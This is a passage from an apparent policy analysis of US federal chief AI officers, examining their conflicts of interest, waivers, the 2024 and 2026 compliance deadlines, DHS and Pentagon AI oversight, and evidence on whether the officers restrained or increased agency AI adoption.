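Denford and colleagues had data on only 17 members of Biden's council and nine of Trump's, while the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council's *Leadership & Members* page lists 21 member agencies. One person more or less would move the Trump figure by 11 percentage points. They also classified Biden's members by their last role before joining the council, but Trump's by their current role. Someone who sits on a council of federal officials will nearly always have a current role in government, so this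 difference alone could produce most of the gap.

The 19% is also hard to reconcile with the Stanford study, which found that only one of 80 CAIOs had come directly from outside government. The membership lists may explain part of the discrepancy, because they include cabinet-level officials who were not working CAIOs, such as Antony Blinken under Biden and Marco Rubio under Trump. They also place Mayer on Trump's council, although GovCIO Media reported that Mayer left the Justice Department in early 2025. The policies alone are better evidence of a change of direction.

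### Where the officers go next

In October 2026, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* reported that, for 27 former CAIOs, time in the post had mostly reinforced the careers they already had. Some individual moves fit that pattern. Eric Sidle, who was both CIO and CAIO at Housing and Urban Development, became CIO at the Interior Department. Travis Hoppe, the first CAIO at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is now chief AI officer at GroundVue, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal CIO who led the council, made a similar move, though he was not an agency CAIO. Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*, reported in July that he was going back to Palantir, which sells data software to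 the government.

CAIOs have some incentive to favour adoption if their next job is likely to involve running or selling technology, because a record of successful launches will help them more than a record of refusals. An officer who blocked a fraud-scoring tool, for example, would find it hard to present that on a CV, and the agency may not want its former officer to discuss it.

The incentive may be modest, though. An officer with an established career elsewhere depends less on the AI title, and so can take more risks in objecting. Some employers will also value a person who knows how to get a system through a strict review. And agencies mostly chose technology managers as CAIOs, so it is not surprising that they went on to manage technology. Their later jobs do not show how they used their powers in office.

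### Reviewing your own systems

A second job can also bias an officer more directly. Suppose the CAIO of the benefits agency is also its CIO, and the CIO's office chose the vendor of the fraud-scoring software, negotiated the contract and promised the deputy secretary large savings. The vendor then refuses to share its data, and the fraud office asks for a waiver from testing. Refusing the waiver will delay a project that the officer's own staff are responsible for, and may also reveal that the CIO's office signed a contract without securing the information needed for testing.

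This matters even if the officer is honest, because people who have spent a year on a project tend to find its remaining risks acceptable. The staff who know most about the software's faults also work for the person who bought it, which may discourage them from speaking up.

M-25-21 deals with only part of this problem. The person who reviews the impact assessment must not have helped develop the system, but could still report to the CIO. The rule does not cover the CAIO's own decisions on waivers and pilots. At the General Services Administration, a board also considers waiver requests, but the CAIO co-chairs it, according to Langevin. European law is stricter about DPOs, who may not hold a second job that creates a conflict of interest.

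Different second jobs create different biases. A chief data officer may be readier than a CIO to hold back a system that relies on poor data. Nick Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a research and advocacy group, told GovCIO Media & Research that combining the data and AI posts gives adoption decisions to someone who understands data quality. The foundation's survey with the consultancy Deloitte found that 30% of responding federal data officers were also CAIOs in 2025, but only 12% of the 189 people invited responded, so that is about seven officers. Hart also said that collaboration with companies and the public had declined significantly, and blamed the strain of combined roles.

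The main argument for dual-hatting is that a CAIO with no other job may have very little power. In Axios' *A chief privacy officer's view of CAIOs* (2024), Jules Polonetsky, a former chief privacy officer at the internet companies DoubleClick and AOL, warned that posts without real power "can just be for show" and wanted CAIOs to have proper tools, staff and authority. A CIO often has all of these already. The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014 gives the CIOs of most large agencies a role in approving technology budgets and contracts, so a CIO who doubts the fraud-scoring software may be able to stop the purchase, a power M-25-21 does not give CAIOs.

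Taka Ariga, who held the AI post, the data post and a third job at the Office of Personnel Management, told GovCIO Media & Research that combining roles could speed up decisions and clarify accountability. Ariga also said that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not", and warned that without clear authority and support the titles could exist mainly for appearances.

Whether one person should be both CIO and CAIO probably depends on which office wants the system. When a separate bureau proposes the software, a CIO who is also CAIO has some distance from the project and the power to block it, and may well be a stronger check than a full-time CAIO with two staff. When the CIO's own office buys the system, as it might with a chatbot for the whole agency, that officer has a reason not to use that power. An agency could keep the combined post but require the deputy secretary to approve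 any waiver or pilot for a system that the CIO's office built or bought.

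## Have US chief AI officers stopped or limited any use of AI?

Federal agencies have twice reached a deadline to apply the minimum practices to each of their riskiest AI systems, be excused from doing so, or stop using the system. The deadlines were 1 December 2024 under M-24-10 and 3 April 2026 under M-25-21. If CAIOs restrain their agencies, evidence of this should appear around those dates. Agencies did end or scale back some systems around the 2026 deadline, but no agency appears to have publicly credited its CAIO with refusing or ending a named use of AI.

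### The 2024 deadline

Most of the systems covered by the 2024 deadline received extensions. M-24-10 let an agency ask OMB for up to a year more if it could not feasibly comply, and FedScoop (2024) reported that these requests were due by 15 October. In the combined inventory that OMB released in December, 37 agencies listed 1,757 uses of AI and classed 227 of them as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The Department of Veterans Affairs had more than half of the 227, according to Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). OMB gave extensions to 206 of the 227, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* (2024). The other 21 had to comply or stop by the original deadline.

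The federal Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", though 91% of these systems received one. Its *AI in Action* also reported that by mid-December agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80% of these systems and independent evaluations for more than 70%. The high rates of both extensions and completed work are possible if most systems were missing only one or two practices.

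According to the council, nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process that let people appeal the result or opt out in favour of a human. This figure is more useful than a count of assessments, because an assessment doesn't restrict a use by itself. Some of these processes probably count as limits, since giving people a way to object changes how a system works. Others won't, because people could already appeal many government decisions before agencies used AI in them.

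The December figures were also incomplete. By 23 January 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* had grown to 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, including 351 that were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The 206 extensions are therefore a share of the December list only.

The extensions would have run out by December 2025, but Vought replaced the memorandum before then and gave agencies until April 2026. The rules therefore allowed a system already running when Young first ordered the safeguards, in March 2024, to operate for two more years without the full set.

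### Waivers and the 2026 deadline

In the meantime, CAIOs granted few waivers, or disclosed few. In autumn 2025 reporters found about 20 of the compliance plans that agencies had to publish under M-25-21. Nearly all described a process for granting waivers, but no agency said it had approved one, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). Four agencies, including Labor and Veterans Affairs, said they had found no use that needed a waiver. The other agencies left this unclear.

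After the April deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The table draws on the replies and updated inventories in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Change around April 2026 | High-impact uses that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or discontinued any use that fell short; gave no number or names | One, which Labor said complied |
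| NASA | Removed uses that fell short; gave no number | One, still without an independent review |
| Veterans Affairs | Retired four deployed high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment | 90 deployed, all with the compliance fields filled in |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot | Two, neither with information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | One deployed, still short of the requirements |
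| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact | No longer applied the practices to either tool |
| General Services Administration | Ended nothing for non-compliance | Unknown, because its inventory did not sort uses by risk |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | None | None listed |
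| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No updated inventory and no reply | Unknown |

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence of restraint, because anyone can find the four systems by comparing two versions of its inventory. Four out of 94 is a small share, and the department did not say whether the four had failed a test, had incomplete paperwork or were not worth the effort. Labor made a broader claim, but outsiders can't check how many high-impact uses it had before the deadline because its earlier inventory did not give risk levels.

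Agencies' press statements did not always match their inventories. A State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, although its inventory listed one use as retired. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that staff were still developing the monitoring and had not finished the independent review.

Reclassifying a system exempts it from the minimum practices, but it can also be correct. Copilot is a general office assistant, and a tool that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. The Environmental Protection Agency's remaining case is more worrying, because the agency still listed the system as deployed after the deadline, although the system did not yet comply.

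FedScoop found one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy. The CAIO had waived independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department classed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. The CAIO may well have been carefully recording an exception that the rules did not require. Still, the decision removed a safeguard, and it is one of the few from the 2026 deadline that an agency explicitly attributed to its CAIO.

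### Homeland Security's inventories

The Department of Homeland Security uses AI on people who have a lot to lose from an error, and its inventories include the most contested systems. Its January 2026 inventory listed more than 200 uses, up nearly 37% since July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the bureau that arrests and deports people, added 25. The department classed 51 of its active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. It determined that another 46 were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that they are.

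One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to photograph people and compare their faces or fingerprints with government records. ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had used it since May 2025. Eight months later, ICE had not finished the impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. ICE also had no fail-safe to limit serious harm, no finished monitoring plan and no way for people to contest a match.

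None of this broke M-25-21 in January, because agencies had until April to comply. But it means no one at the department, including the CAIO, had held the app back until the assessment was done. In April, FedScoop still listed the app among the department's deployed high-impact uses.

The 46 exempted uses included ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information from documents such as warrants and criminal records. The department reasoned that its output consists only of standardised addresses and is not a principal basis for any decision or action that significantly affects individuals. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), Froude, a research analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, described ELITE as an app that ICE uses to map potential deportation targets in an area, and called it a fallacy to treat a tool as low-risk because a human reviews its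 output.

The department is right that an address doesn't determine whether someone can legally be deported. But M-25-21 covers "actions" as well as decisions, and the address seems fairly central to the action of sending agents to a home. According to DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial guide to the inventory, the CAIO reviews each use and determines whether it is high-impact, so the department's CAIO probably made or approved this finding. If so, the officer used the power to classify systems mostly to confirm that safeguards did not apply.

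The department missed the April deadline and published its update in July. Darrell West of Brookings rejected the partial government shutdown, then more than 50 days old, as an excuse, since agencies had known the date for a year. By July the department had filled in most of the missing safeguard entries. It had also made a series of other changes, which FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) described:

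| System | Change by July 2026 | Reason the department gave |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Score, which rated from one to five how likely an immigrant was to abscond | ICE retired it after seven years | None |
| Screening tool that scored job applicants' résumés | ICE retired it within about six months | None |
| FLIR 280 HD, which detected people in distress in the water | The Coast Guard retired it | None |
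| Licence-plate capture and analysis | ICE moved it from deployment back to a pilot and deleted its safeguard entries | None |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | CBP reclassified it as not high-impact and deleted its safeguard entries | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database, which uses face recognition to detect visa fraud | The department reclassified it as not high-impact | Its output is not a principal basis for decisions |
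| Answer Engine, an airport security screening tool | The department reclassified it as high-impact | None |

Hurricane Score's retirement is the most substantial termination in the US record. ICE used the tool on people living in the community while their immigration cases continued, and a high score marked someone as a flight risk. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. The approaching deadline may also have been a cause, since ICE would have had to assess and defend a model that predicts people's behaviour from their personal characteristics. In January NBC News reported that an error in an AI screening tool had sent ICE recruits to offices without training, though it was unclear whether this was the résumé tool.

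Retiring these tools was restraint in the sense that ICE stopped using them, but it is unknown whether the CAIO had anything to do with it.

The licence-plate tool shows how the exemption for pilots can weaken a deadline. It had been in operation since September 2025, and its safeguards were all still "in progress". Once ICE called it a pilot, the agency no longer had to finish them, provided that the pilot was limited in scale and duration. The change was a constraint only if ICE cut back the tool's use rather than letting agents continue as before. M-25-21 requires the CAIO to certify a pilot, so at some point an officer should have had to choose between limiting the tool and merely relabelling it.

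ICE had also used a high-impact translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the department and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal standards of transparency. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology was a little more generous. He credited the department with revising its list during the year and praised the detail in the translation entry. He also praised the upgrade of Answer Engine, the only change that brought a system under the safeguards.

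Auditors had warned about weak oversight much earlier. In February 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the department did not verify whether the systems on its list were AI. One of the two cybersecurity entries GAO checked was not. The department's inspector general later found shortcomings in how it carried out its AI strategy, oversaw AI and reported on it, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*.

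### The directive that lets the officer waive prohibitions

A revised version of the department's AI policy, Directive 139-08, took effect in September 2026. It lets the CAIO waive any requirement in the directive, including its prohibitions on certain uses of AI, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). The prohibitions date from the original directive of January 2025. One of them, almost unchanged in the revision, forbids improperly using AI to watch or track people systematically or on a large scale, or to predict their emotional state or future behaviour.

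Bowman objected that the officer could lift a prohibition indefinitely, without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without telling Congress or the public. The revision also narrowed the chief privacy officer's task from ensuring that AI does not erode privacy protections to ensuring that it complies with them.

A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". Because M-25-21 is government-wide policy, the CAIO cannot use the directive to excuse a high-impact system from testing without also meeting OMB's conditions for a waiver and reporting it. The limit offers much less protection where the department's own rules are stricter than the law or OMB policy. Levinson-Waldman called the waiver provision "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through", and expected any competent CAIO to be able to write a justification that explained away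 a conflict with other policies.

The department gave FedScoop no reason for the new power. In the month the directive took effect, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people and flag possible crime or fraud before it happens. An ICE spokesperson said that its information office would check any AI used in that work for compliance with the directive. This responds to the criticism that ICE would ignore the rules, but not that the CAIO could lift them.

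The power to waive the ban on predicting behaviour is mainly useful for systems that the department would otherwise have to call improper. The ban seems to cover only "improper" uses, so a harmless tool, such as one that forecasts how crowds will move in an evacuation, should not need a waiver. There is still a reasonable general case for waivers, because people who write prohibitions can't foresee every emergency or every harmless tool that a ban might catch.

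Wilkinson reported no case in which an officer had used this power. When the directive became public, it was unclear to outsiders who had held the post since August. The power could in principle make the officer a stronger check, since a bureau that wants an exception has to ask the CAIO, who may refuse. Its effect will depend on how willing the officer is to refuse without protection from dismissal.

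### The Pentagon's responsible AI staff

GAO noted in 2025 that the Pentagon does not have to publish an inventory of its AI systems, so outsiders can't use one to look for retired systems. They can instead look at the people whose job is to oversee the Pentagon's AI. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the department carries out "Responsible AI", its name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy.

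The work belongs to a Responsible AI Division inside the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), the Pentagon's counterpart to a CAIO. That office also leads AI adoption across the department. Officials told GAO that even the division's task was to accelerate adoption, by building trust through testing and monitoring and by streamlining rules that slowed it. The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved the office under the official in charge of research and engineering. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that Andrew Mapes, one of the office's acting leaders, said the move would help it deliver AI faster, while some analysts had warned that it could bury the work.

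A 2023 memo authorised ten responsible AI positions at the Pentagon's AI oversight office. The office had filled three by February 2026, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured.

A three-person team had little chance of checking the systems itself. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. The department's 2022 plan also had the CDAO issue guidance and left the military services and defence agencies to apply it. The team therefore depended on persuading and helping them, mainly through a working council.

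The council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they faced in those months. For example, the Air Force struggled to get examples of good practice from others while it built its own oversight system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan.

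GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and four had not identified its operational risks. But nine had set up or started to set up an oversight body. GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department.

The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* examined the office's strategy and policy work. The inspector general concluded in the summary that the office needed to act to ensure effective governance. The stated concern was that the department might otherwise miss the full benefits of AI.

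More staff would not necessarily have led to more limits on AI use. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy under which responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Usage policies are AI companies' rules for how customers may use their products. Under that strategy, a fully staffed division would spend some time removing limits. The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

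### Thresholds set above the officer

Individual CAIOs don't make some of the most important decisions about limiting AI. In August 2026, for example, OPM, the government's personnel office, advised that common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop, the advice covered tools that evaluate applicants, write job announcements, review files before an offer and analyse hiring data. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argued that failing to adopt AI might be making federal hiring slower and worse.

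For a tool to be exempt, the official's independent review has to give the decision its own justification. OPM did not claim that having a human in the process is enough. It also reminded agencies that a high-impact label does not prohibit a use.

In January, ICE classed its résumé tool as high-impact, so it had to complete testing, an impact assessment and an independent review. An agency that buys a similar tool now can cite OPM's advice and skip all three, as long as officials actually review each applicant's file themselves.

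The condition about independent review may be hard to meet. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October an IT official at the Agriculture Department called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop after staff cuts. If that is true elsewhere, agencies will exempt tools on the basis of human review that their staff do not have time to do. Someone would need to check whether officials ever depart from the tool's recommendation, and a CAIO is well placed to do so.

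Central decisions can also restrict AI use. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned civilian agencies from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Chen 2026, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*). No agency has attributed so clear a prohibition to its own CAIO, and the ban left individual CAIOs nothing to decide.

### Restraint in private

The public record probably makes CAIOs look more lenient than they are. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver they grant, but not of the waiver requests a CAIO refuses or the pilots a CAIO declines to certify.

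Inventories do include a few projects that agencies dropped early. CBP, for example, retired a coding tool that it had listed as still in pre-deployment. But the entry does not record who decided this or why, and the department gave no explanation for deleting the entry for another tool, which helped staff answer travellers' questions.

CAIOs may have limited some uses of AI without the public learning of it, but how much is a matter of judgement. If they often blocked systems that powerful bureaus wanted, a vendor or a frustrated official would probably have complained to the press by now, and the trade reporters who cover these agencies closely have described no such fight. This is some evidence that CAIOs don't often refuse large projects. It is weaker evidence about small ones, because a CAIO can send a proposal back with questions and never hear of it again. Agencies also have little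 reason to publicize refusals while the White House describes their CAIOs as advocates for AI.

Auditors could find out more than the inventories show. GAO learned by asking officials that the Pentagon's council had stopped meeting, and it could ask CAIOs for every waiver and pilot they had turned down. Public records requests can also help. Democracy Forward used one to obtain documents showing that Homeland Security had worked on its surveillance system with another contractor since at least 2020.

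## Have US chief AI officers increased adoption?

Federal agencies report about five times as many uses of AI as they did in 2023, the year Biden ordered them to name chief AI officers. The officers probably caused only a small part of that growth. The best-documented case of an officer increasing adoption is a chatbot at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, but political pressure may explain some of that project's speed.

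### Growth in the inventories

The yearly totals below come mostly from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). They leave out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

| Inventory | Uses of AI | Agencies | Uses in the riskiest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 21 | No comparable count |
| 2024, first release | 1,757 | 37 | 227 |
| 2024, later version | 2,133 | 41 | 351 |
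| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 | 445 |

Published growth rates for 2025 differ because they start from different versions of the 2024 list. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a 105% increase from the first version. Brookings measured from the later, fuller version and got 69%, which is the better figure.

Even the 69% increase overstates new activity. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to include research and development projects, and that the jump did not reflect a major change in strategy or actual use (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the government-wide increase is about 51%.

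Other counting rules hide growth. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report 20 everyday uses collectively, including drafting documents, writing code and summarising long reports, so a chatbot used daily by thousands of people can take up one line in the inventory, the same as a prototype with three users. Agencies must also list tools still in development and keep retired tools on the list for a year. FedScoop reported that about 9% of the 2025 entries were retired, and Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries with a known status were pilots or not yet deployed.

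The number of high-impact uses rose in 2025, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Relabelling existing systems explains only a little of the fall. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 32 had lost the risky label and eight had gained it. Putting the 32 back would raise the share to just over 13%. The narrower definition may have had more effect on new systems, which had no earlier label to compare.

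For office tools, a better measure is how many staff have access to them. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the CFO Act agencies reported giving 10,000 or more employees access to at least one major chatbot. That is a large change in a short time, although the figure doesn't show how many employees use the chatbots.

### Growth in contracts

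Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched for federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to these contracts, up from $675 million in the researchers' 2024 study. The contracts' potential value, which agencies may never spend in full, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. A later article by Denford and colleagues gives the earlier commitment as $355 million, but that was the potential value of the contracts in their 2022 study.

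These figures do not give a yearly growth rate, because the latest batch of contracts covers two and a half years and the one before it covers 20 months at most. Some of the increase may also come from labelling, because vendors and officials now have more reason to put "AI" in a contract's description.

The Pentagon accounts for 98.9% of the potential contract value in 2026, which leaves about $1.1 billion for all other agencies combined. Contract data and inventories therefore cover almost separate parts of the government. At NASA, the value of AI contracts fell from $47 million to $45 million while the list of AI uses grew more than twentyfold. This fits NASA's explanation that it had mainly changed its reporting.

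In *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) found that potential value had already risen from $355 million to $4.6 billion by about September 2023, before Biden ordered agencies to name CAIOs. The federal mandate therefore cannot have caused that growth, though the Pentagon's digital and AI office, which opened in 2022, may have contributed to it.

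### Other causes of the growth

White House pressure is the most obvious alternative explanation. Both administrations told agencies to use more AI, and M-25-21 made promoting AI the CAIO's first duty. Brookings interviewed 11 current and former federal employees and found that White House directives had often given technologists cover to try new things. Several who had successfully expanded a pilot also stressed the importance of a supportive supervisor. That supervisor could as easily be a bureau head as a CAIO.

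The products also improved. Natalie Buda Smith, director of digital strategy at the Library of Congress, said in October 2026 that many tools had become dramatically better within a year, Will reported. Library staff now often propose more AI experiments than her team can support. The library is part of the legislative branch, so OMB's mandate doesn't cover it. This is one official's account of one institution, but it suggests that demand can grow quickly without a mandated CAIO.

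Price probably mattered a great deal for chatbot adoption, since an agency doesn't need a CAIO to find the money for a leading chatbot that costs $1 per user. GSA negotiates a single price for the whole government under a programme called OneGov. One such deal gave agencies Anthropic's Claude for $1 per user, and the company extended it by a month in September 2026, according to *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles 2026).

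These prices are now changing. Robles (2026), in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, described OpenAI's move from a flat fee to charges based on use. In October, FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reported that agencies would get 40% off Anthropic's usage charges. If use falls sharply under the new pricing, the earlier growth owed a lot to the $1 deals. There will be a stronger case for giving CAIOs who argued for the tools some of the credit if use holds up.

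### Comparing agencies

The available data do not allow a fair comparison of growth in AI use among agencies with a full-time CAIO, a CAIO who also has another job, or no CAIO. Most CAIOs hold a second post, so there are few full-time officers to study, and public rosters do not reliably distinguish a vacant post from an unannounced appointment.

Neither the Justice Department nor the Energy Department had a publicly identifiable CAIO, but Justice's reported AI uses grew more slowly than the rest of the government's in 2025, and Energy's grew much faster. Justice's rose 31%, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*, and the FBI's rose from 19 to 50. Energy's rose 330%, but its total had also swung in earlier years, at least once because the department changed what it counted as research.

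Agency size would also distort the comparison. Large agencies reported an average of 211 AI uses in 2025, mid-sized ones 48 and small ones five, according to Brookings. If large agencies are also more likely to have full-time CAIOs, those officers might appear to increase adoption only because their agencies are larger.

### The GSA chatbot

Zach Whitman is GSA's CAIO and chief data officer. GSA gave its staff a chatbot in March 2025, after a long development period in which an AI safety team evaluated several vendors, according to FedScoop's *GSA is planning to bring its chatbot to the rest of government*. Staff could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Whitman then promoted a version that other agencies could run in their own isolated environments, arguing that agencies were all building the same thing. GSA launched it as USAi in August 2025, at no charge.

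Whitman's part in this is unusually clear, because Whitman presented the plan in public, discussed it with other agencies and prepared GSA's AI strategy. *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Whitman, 2025) makes the chatbot the first of the strategy's three tiers and describes its purpose as "enterprise access and cultural adoption". But Dataconomy reported that allies of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had pushed GSA to speed up the chatbot during mass layoffs. The chatbot's long development suggests that GSA would have built something similar without this pressure, though DOGE may have determined how soon staff got it.

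Many staff tried the chatbot at first, but few used it often. GSA analysed the logs for the first five weeks and found that 3,959 people, about 35% of staff, had tried it. The median user entered six prompts. About 9% of staff used it weekly and 2%, or roughly 230 people, used it at least daily.

Less than three months later, Stephen Ehikian, the agency's acting head, said that half of GSA's employees used the tool every day. FedScoop's *GSA acting head says nearly half of agency workforce is using GSAi* said it was unclear how GSA had calculated the figure. Use may well have grown after the first weeks, but a rise from 2% to 50% would be extraordinary. The evaluation is stronger evidence because it includes an explanation of what was counted.

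The evaluation also included a survey of 281 employees, in which frequent users were over-represented. A third of respondents named inaccurate content as a barrier to using the chatbot more, and a third named poor output. Just over half said its main drawback was that it did not fit into their existing work. FedScoop reported that Whitman's team was still trying to quantify what agencies gain from chatbots, and that Whitman acknowledged "drawbacks" to a shared service.

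Whitman's team also held some products back. In summer 2025 it was testing Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, and Whitman said GSA would not deploy it until the safety team had assessed it. By then xAI had announced that agencies could buy Grok through GSA. The CAIO's review therefore covered GSA's own chatbot but not the products GSA offered other agencies.

### Elsa and StateChat

The evidence that Jeremy Walsh increased adoption at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is much weaker. Walsh, previously chief technologist at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, became the FDA's first CAIO in early 2025. The agency launched Elsa, a generative AI tool for its staff, shortly afterwards, and Walsh left in June 2026, according to GovCIO Media. Its account doesn't say how many people used Elsa or mention any problems that followed. The timing of the launch doesn't show whether Walsh sped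 up the project or inherited it nearly finished.

The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, reportedly saves staff time, but it has no documented link to the CAIO. Gray Barrett, who leads the department's efforts to get staff using AI, estimated at the conference Will covered that the chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average. That would be a substantial gain for a large department, but because Barrett is in charge of promoting the tool, the estimate needs support from usage records or a controlled comparison.

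### What CAIOs could not deliver

The largest agencies' share of all reported uses rose from 69% in 2024 to 76% in 2025. If CAIOs were strong promoters, one might have expected the mandate to help weaker agencies catch up. The 11 small agencies on the list reported 60 uses between them. Brookings suggested that differences in mission and resources each explain part of the gap. Denford and colleagues expected such gaps under a policy that lets each agency move at its own speed, and thought the CAIO council could help spread staff and methods.

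Agencies have few AI specialists. About 1,600 of the 56,000 technical job listings that the government posted from 2016 to early 2026 mentioned AI skills. Agencies posted 318 such listings in 2024, but only 160 for full-time AI roles from January 2025 to March 2026. The federal workforce shrank by about 250,000 over those 15 months, and those who left included people who had spent years persuading colleagues to try new technology.

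The cuts also made some remaining staff suspicious of AI. DOGE presented it as a way to reduce the workforce, and Brookings argued that employees who feared for their jobs may have been slow to adopt it or quietly blocked pilots. A CAIO can offer training and reassurance, but cannot credibly promise that no one will lose their job because a tool makes work more efficient.

Several other obstacles are outside a CAIO's control. Agencies begin preparing a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year starts, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to get OMB's approval before surveying the public, which can delay feedback on a new tool by six to nine months. Some senior officials told technologists that they were interested but had no money to spare.

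Staff cuts can also push agencies towards more AI. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", was an IT programme manager and security lead, not the department's CAIO. Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, with minimal access to other systems and continuous monitoring. An agency that followed this advice would use more AI because it had fewer staff, whatever its CAIO did, and it would also have fewer people to notice mistakes.

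### Does review speed adoption?

CAIOs who have to both promote AI and manage its risks often say that managing the risks helps them promote it. They argue that employees avoid a tool if they don't know what they may type into it, and managers avoid approving one if they expect to be blamed for its errors. A clear rule or a completed security review removes some of that worry. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health made a related point, saying that the institute was building its AI policies and data controls now because waiting would make the job "like herding cats".

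GSA's survey gives this argument some support. The 33 respondents who had never used generative AI most often chose training on what they were allowed to do with the chatbot. Occasional users wanted the same information. But the barrier those 33 chose most often was that they didn't think AI was useful for their work, and safeguards wouldn't change that.

The idea that sharing a review saves time has better support. GSA wrote that security, compliance and technical barriers had made it difficult for employees to adopt AI, and that this showed the need for a government-run platform. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said that USAi spares agencies a months-long security approval because GSA does the "boring work" of purchasing and testing for everyone (FedScoop, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, 2026). Palmer was promoting a product that had just begun to charge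 fees (Will, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, 2026). Still, one thorough review plausibly takes less time than twenty separate ones.

This is an argument for efficient review, with the concession that review can slow agencies down. Brookings listed the same security approvals among the obstacles to adoption, because agencies often have to repeat them when a system changes significantly.

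Agencies have also deployed many systems without finishing their reviews. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required safeguard information or listed a safeguard as still in progress. Some of these gaps may be missing paperwork, but they suggest that agencies felt confident enough to proceed without a completed review.

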